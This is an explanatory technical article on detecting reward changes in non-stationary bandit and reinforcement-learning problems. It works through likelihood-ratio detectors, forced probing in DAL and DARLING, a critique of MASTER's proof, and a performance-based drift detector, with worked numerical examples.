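*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) gives agents a pain-like signal to encourage them to explore. In a small grid world, food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step lifetime. In one group, agents with a "chronic" version of the signal collected an average reward of 4,215, compared with 3,814 for agents with a "normal" version. When the food stayed in place for a 2,500-step lifetime, both collected about 2,295. The signal's form therefore mattered more when rewards moved, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction errors.

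In both tests, the reward moved away from its old location, so the agents could detect the change by behaving as usual. The landing task by Störck and colleagues is similar. The agent cannot see which pad is the target, but the small rewards it receives along the way depend on the target's position, so switching the target soon changes those rewards. None of these tests covers the case where an untried option improves and everything else stays the same.

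Good results on fixed tasks such as the Atari games may not carry over to changing ones either. The 2025 thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* compared several exploration methods on tasks that changed after training. The methods that learned best before the change did not necessarily adapt best afterwards. In continuous control tasks, methods based on randomness adapted best, which is a reason to include a simple random baseline when testing any error-based switch.

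## What can statistical change detectors guarantee?

A statistical change detector lets its designer choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and set the threshold accordingly. The threshold of an error-based switch is usually tuned by hand, so nobody knows in advance how often ordinary noise will trigger it. For a statistical detector, there is also an upper bound on how long it takes to react to a real change, provided it receives enough rewards from the action that changed.

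### One average or two

The generalised likelihood ratio test looks for a change in the list of rewards that one action has given. It compares how well a single average fits the whole list with how well two averages fit it, one for the rewards before some point and one for those after. For n rewards between 0 and 1, split after reward t, the score is

$$G_t = t\,d(a,m) + (n-t)\,d(b,m)$$

$$d(p,q) = p\,\bigl[\ln p - \ln q\bigr] + (1-p)\,\bigl[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

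where a is the average before the split, b is the average after it, and m is the average of the whole list. The function d(p,q) is zero if p equals q and increases as they move apart. The score is therefore high if both parts are long and their averages differ. The detector calculates it for every possible split and raises an alarm if the highest score reaches

$$\ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}$$

where δ is the intended probability of a false alarm at any time during the run. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, use this threshold with δ = 1/√T. For a run of T = 50,000 steps, δ is about 0.0045.

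Suppose the agent in our two-action example has tried B 100 times, with an average reward of 0.4, when B's true average rises to 0.9. After 30 more tries that average 0.9, the overall average is 0.515. The score for a split at the change is 100 × 0.0268 + 30 × 0.344, or about 13.0, which is above the threshold of 12.7. One try earlier, the score was just below the threshold.

If the agent tries B once in 40 steps, the alarm comes about 1,200 steps (about 30 tries) after the change, and the agent loses about 350 units of reward in the meantime. The ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 tries B equally often, but it needed only five tries and lost 58 units.

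The wait depends on the agent's earlier data, the size of the change and the threshold. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) also gives a much stricter threshold, which it describes as valid for a history of any length. The table applies both thresholds to our example with δ = 0.0045.

| Earlier tries of B | B's new average | Threshold | Tries until the alarm | Steps, at one try in 40 |
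|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | practical | no alarm | – |
| 100 | 0.9 | practical | 30 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | practical | 30 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | practical | 145 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 0.9 | strict | no alarm | – |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | strict | 137 | about 5,500 |

A long history doesn't slow the test down, because the detector gives the new rewards their own average. After 1,000 old tries, it needs only 30 new ones, while the agent with plain averages needed 667. However, the detector can't detect the change if the history is very short. With ten earlier tries, the score can't exceed 7.5 however many new rewards arrive, because ten rewards are weak evidence of B's old average.

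The experiments in both papers use the practical threshold. The 0.45% false-alarm rate is therefore a target in those experiments, not a proven limit.

### What the delay buys

If every reward equalled its average, the detector would perform worse than a well-chosen constant ε. Suppose B rises once, halfway through a run of a million steps. An agent using the detector at the best probing rate would lose nearly 3,000 units in total, compared with about 1,100 for one using the best constant ε.

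But if B's rewards are either 0 or 1, an agent with a step size of 0.1 is easily misled. Four rewards of 1 in a row raise its estimate of B from 0.4 to 0.61, above A's 0.6. While B's average is still 0.4, four given tries have a 2.6% chance of all returning 1. At one try in 40 steps, a run of 50,000 steps contains 1,250 tries of B and about 19 streaks of four or more 1s.

After 100 rewards that averaged 0.4, the detector would need 16 rewards of 1 in a row to signal a change. If the mean reward is still 0.4, the chance that 16 given tries all return 1 is about one in 2.3 million. The agent can therefore keep a precise long-run average for each action and discard it only when there is strong evidence against it.

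A larger δ shortens the delay only slightly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of δ. Allowing ten times the false-alarm rate lowers the threshold by 2.3, which shortens the delay by about six tries of B in our example.

### Probe, test, reset

A detector also needs recent samples from the action whose rewards changed, but an algorithm designed for fixed problems collects very few from B. Forced probing addresses this by having the agent take scheduled actions to check whether the environment has changed.

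Detection Augmented Learning, or DAL, adds forced probing and a detector to an ordinary bandit algorithm, the learner. DAL works in cycles. In each cycle, the agent

1. takes every action on a fixed probing list once,
2. tests the rewards from those probes for a change, and
3. lets the learner choose the actions for the rest of the cycle.

If the detector raises an alarm, DAL resets the learner and clears all recorded rewards. The learner doesn't receive the rewards from the probes, so between changes it works as it would in a fixed problem, and its usual guarantee applies.

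Because of this separation, DAL's regret is at most about that of a learner restarted at every true change point, plus the regret from probing. If the learner's regret on a fixed problem grows with √T and there are c changes, DAL's regret grows with √(cT), ignoring logarithmic factors. DAL doesn't need c as an input, unlike the sliding windows and many of the restart schedules discussed earlier. The bound assumes that the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

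The probing list can be short if rewards have a known structure. Suppose there are 100 actions, each described by ten features, and an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Ten suitably chosen actions are enough to reveal any change in the weights. If the agent picks several items at once and receives only their total reward, the list must be chosen more carefully, because a rise of 0.2 in one item's reward and a fall of 0.2 in another's cancel out if the agent always probes the two together.

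DAL also restarts after harmless changes. If B falls from 0.4 to 0.1, A is still the best action, but the detector raises an alarm once it has enough data, and the learner starts again from nothing.

### How DAL performed

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on nine kinds of bandit problem, with 50,000 steps per run and 15 runs per setting. The rewards changed abruptly at random times, on average about 9, 76 or 660 times per run. In further tests, the rewards drifted steadily throughout the run.

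DAL outperformed the competing methods, including some that need to know in advance how much the rewards will change. Its lead narrowed when there were 660 changes, an average of 76 steps apart, and DAL missed more of them. On nine benchmarks built from real data, including news clicks, stock prices and clinical trials, DAL performed best or close to it.

These results are weak evidence for forced probing, though. For two actions and 50,000 steps, if the logarithm in the published formula for the probing rate is natural, the formula gives a cycle of about 74,000 steps. Without an alarm, the agent would therefore probe each action once at the start and never again. In problems with a limited set of actions, the detector also received the rewards from the learner's own choices, and it probably relied mainly on those. Each abrupt change also redrew all the rewards, so the reward for the learner's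 preferred action usually changed too. The experiments did not isolate the case in which B improves and A stays the same.

A smaller experiment did test the probes alone, on linear problems with an average of 9.3 changes in 50,000 steps. When the agent probed in a fixed order, it detected an average of 5.1 changes, after a mean delay of 1,624 steps. In a second version, the agent still probed every action on the list regularly, but it chose some of its probes to favour actions whose rewards already showed signs of a change. This raised the average number of detected changes to 6.3 and cut the mean delay to 1,030 steps, but regret stayed about the same.

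The advantage was clearer over a million steps. The mean delay fell from 7,482 steps to 3,288, and regret fell by 13%. The agent detected 13.9 of 15.7 changes, up from 13.1.

### When rewards drift

DAL's guarantee does not cover gradual drift. In a separate experiment, Gerogiannis and colleagues moved the reward weights by a small random amount at every step and compared DAL with WeightUCB, which gradually reduces the influence of old rewards. WeightUCB received the true amount of variation in each run, which gave it an advantage over DAL.

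DAL did much better than WeightUCB under slow drift. At the smallest step sizes, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one type of problem with a logistic reward curve and 7.3 times DAL's in another. In linear problems, WeightUCB did better than DAL when the weights could move by more than about 0.1 per step, which is fast because the weight vector's maximum length was 1. In the first logistic problem, where the maximum length was 3, WeightUCB began to do better at about 1 per step. In the second, its regret was still 3–4% higher than DAL's at that step size.

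The proposed explanation is that slowly drifting rewards are almost fixed over short periods, so the learner's estimates remain useful until the accumulated change is large enough to trigger a restart. When rewards drift quickly, the estimates become wrong before the detector has enough evidence, so a method that continuously forgets old rewards performs better.

### Detecting changes in full decision processes

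In a problem with several states, the rewards or the transitions may change, and the agent has to reach a state before it can test anything there. DARLING (April 2026) extends DAL's approach to this setting. It divides the run into T episodes of H steps each and reserves some for probing, in which the agent chooses every action at random.

DARLING keeps a separate list of rewards for every combination of state, action and step number. For transitions, it records a 1 for each possible next state if the agent arrived there and a 0 if it didn't. A change in a transition probability shifts the average of these zeros and ones, so the same test works for both rewards and transitions.

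This takes 1,100 lists for one of the test problems, a combination lock with ten states, two actions and five steps. Each list can cause a false alarm, so the probabilities add up. With δ = 0.0045, the sum is 4.9, which gives no guarantee because it exceeds 1. The theorem requires δ to be below 1/T, which keeps the sum below about 2% when T is 50,000.

With S states, A actions and c changes, DARLING's regret grows at most as

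$$\sqrt{S A H^3 c\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case, so only constants and logarithms separate the two bounds. Four times as many changes double the bound.

The proof of the lower bound resembles the argument about the neglected action B. It uses two versions of a problem. In the first, one choice is slightly better than all the others. In the second, the choice that the algorithm is expected to try least often is even better than that one.

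DARLING's upper bound depends on two conditions:

- **Reachability.** Random actions must reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability.
- **Separation.** Changes must be far enough apart for the agent to detect one and then collect enough data to recognise the next.

A detector can need a very large number of episodes when the changed reward is hard to reach. Suppose the only change is a new reward at the end of a five-move route, and the agent has four actions in each state. Random actions complete the route about once in 1,024 attempts. Observing the reward 30 times would therefore take about 31,000 probing episodes, or 1.2 million episodes in total if the agent probes in one episode out of 40.

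DARLING also has a version for problems with very many states where known features determine the rewards and transitions. The agent then needs to monitor only a small set of state-action pairs at each step, as long as random actions reach those pairs often enough.

In ten test problems with 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every competing method, under both abrupt changes and drift. The most difficult setting had an average of 659 changes. Almost all of the tests violated the reachability and separation conditions, so the good results came mostly from settings that the theorem does not cover.

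In all five tabular problems, an abrupt change made the agent's old best option worse. In the combination lock, for example, the two ends swapped rewards of 1 and 0.25, so an agent at the better end would see its reward fall immediately. These tests don't show how DARLING responds when only a neglected option improves.

### The dispute over MASTER

MASTER, a method that Wei and Luo published in 2021, is also designed to handle changes without advance knowledge of how often they occur. It starts copies of the learner at random times and checks whether they perform worse than their guarantees for a fixed problem allow. If they do, MASTER treats this as a sign of change and restarts.

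Gerogiannis and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that MASTER takes too long to react. Guarantees of this kind are conservative, so the agent's results have to become extremely bad before they violate one. The researchers calculate that in their tabular test problems, MASTER would need at least 1.442 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its alarm could go off, which would take more than 450 million years at 1,000 episodes per second.

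The other objection is to Lemma 17 in the proof. MASTER divides time into blocks and starts copies of the learner at random times within each block. A block ends early if a copy triggers an alarm. The proof calculates the probability that a copy starts at a particular time, given that the block hasn't ended yet. But whether the block has ended depends on which copies started, so this condition changes the probability. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, the proof doesn't account for this, and removing the condition doesn't repair the proof. They doubt there is an easy fix.

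If they are right, MASTER has no valid proof of its regret bound, but the bound could still be true. Even then, the bound is larger than DARLING's by a factor of H in tabular problems, or five in the combination lock. The objection about the alarm doesn't depend on Lemma 17, and it matters more to anyone who wants to use MASTER.

The critics have an interest in the outcome, since they propose competing methods. Their calculation also relies on a theorem from their own earlier paper, and the DAL paper repeats the criticism without checking it independently. Because the critics object specifically to Lemma 17, another specialist could settle that part of the dispute by checking its proof.

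A similar calculation shows that DARLING's detector could never have raised an alarm in its own combination-lock experiment if probing followed the published formula. Again with natural logarithms, the formula schedules one probing episode in about 5,200 until the first alarm, which gives ten in the whole run and at most ten entries in any list. Ten entries can't produce a score above 6.9, and the threshold is 8.9. Either probing was more frequent than the formula specifies, or DARLING's lead on this problem came from its learner and not its detector. The listed competing methods do not include the same learner without a detector, which would have separated the two effects.

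### Watching the agent's own performance

Monitoring the agent's total reward takes less work than testing every action. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) describes a detector of this kind. The detector needs no probing and no separate list for each state, so it also works with neural networks and continuous states.

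An agent's total reward can change just because its policy has changed. To correct for this, the detector takes two batches of episodes from different times and reweights both to estimate the total reward a third policy would have received. If that policy would choose an action twice as often as the agent did, the rewards that follow the action count double. If the environment has not changed, the two estimates should agree apart from noise.

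A statistical test compares the estimates, with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. A counter goes up by one each time the test finds a difference and down by one otherwise, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the counter reaches three. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the first false alarm comes after about 8,000 tests on average, compared with 20 if a single positive test were enough to raise it.

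The detector was tested on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. Partway through training, a growing error was added to the agent's reading of its speed. In all 50 runs of each setting, the detector found the change and raised no false alarms. The average delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 training rounds of 100 episodes each.

The reweighting works only if the agent's policies stay similar. The researchers therefore reduced the learning rate to one five-hundredth of its usual value while the detector was active, so the agent learned very little until an alarm. After an alarm, they restored the learning rate and cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients. These changes usually helped the agent recover, but they were not designed to restart exploration.

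Canonaco and colleagues state that their detector finds only changes that affect the agent's performance, and they consider other changes less important in practice. That view is reasonable if B falls from 0.4 to 0.1, since the agent has no reason to react. But the detector also misses B's rise to 0.9 if the agent keeps taking A.

Even if the agent sometimes takes B, its total reward contains little evidence of the change. Suppose it takes B on 1% of steps, B's average reward rises by 0.5, and each batch contains 20,000 steps with rewards of 0 or 1. The rise increases the overall average by only 0.005, about one standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two batches. The agent could detect the change from the same data by comparing only B's rewards, about 200 per batch, because the rise of 0.5 is about 12 standard deviations of the noise in that comparison.
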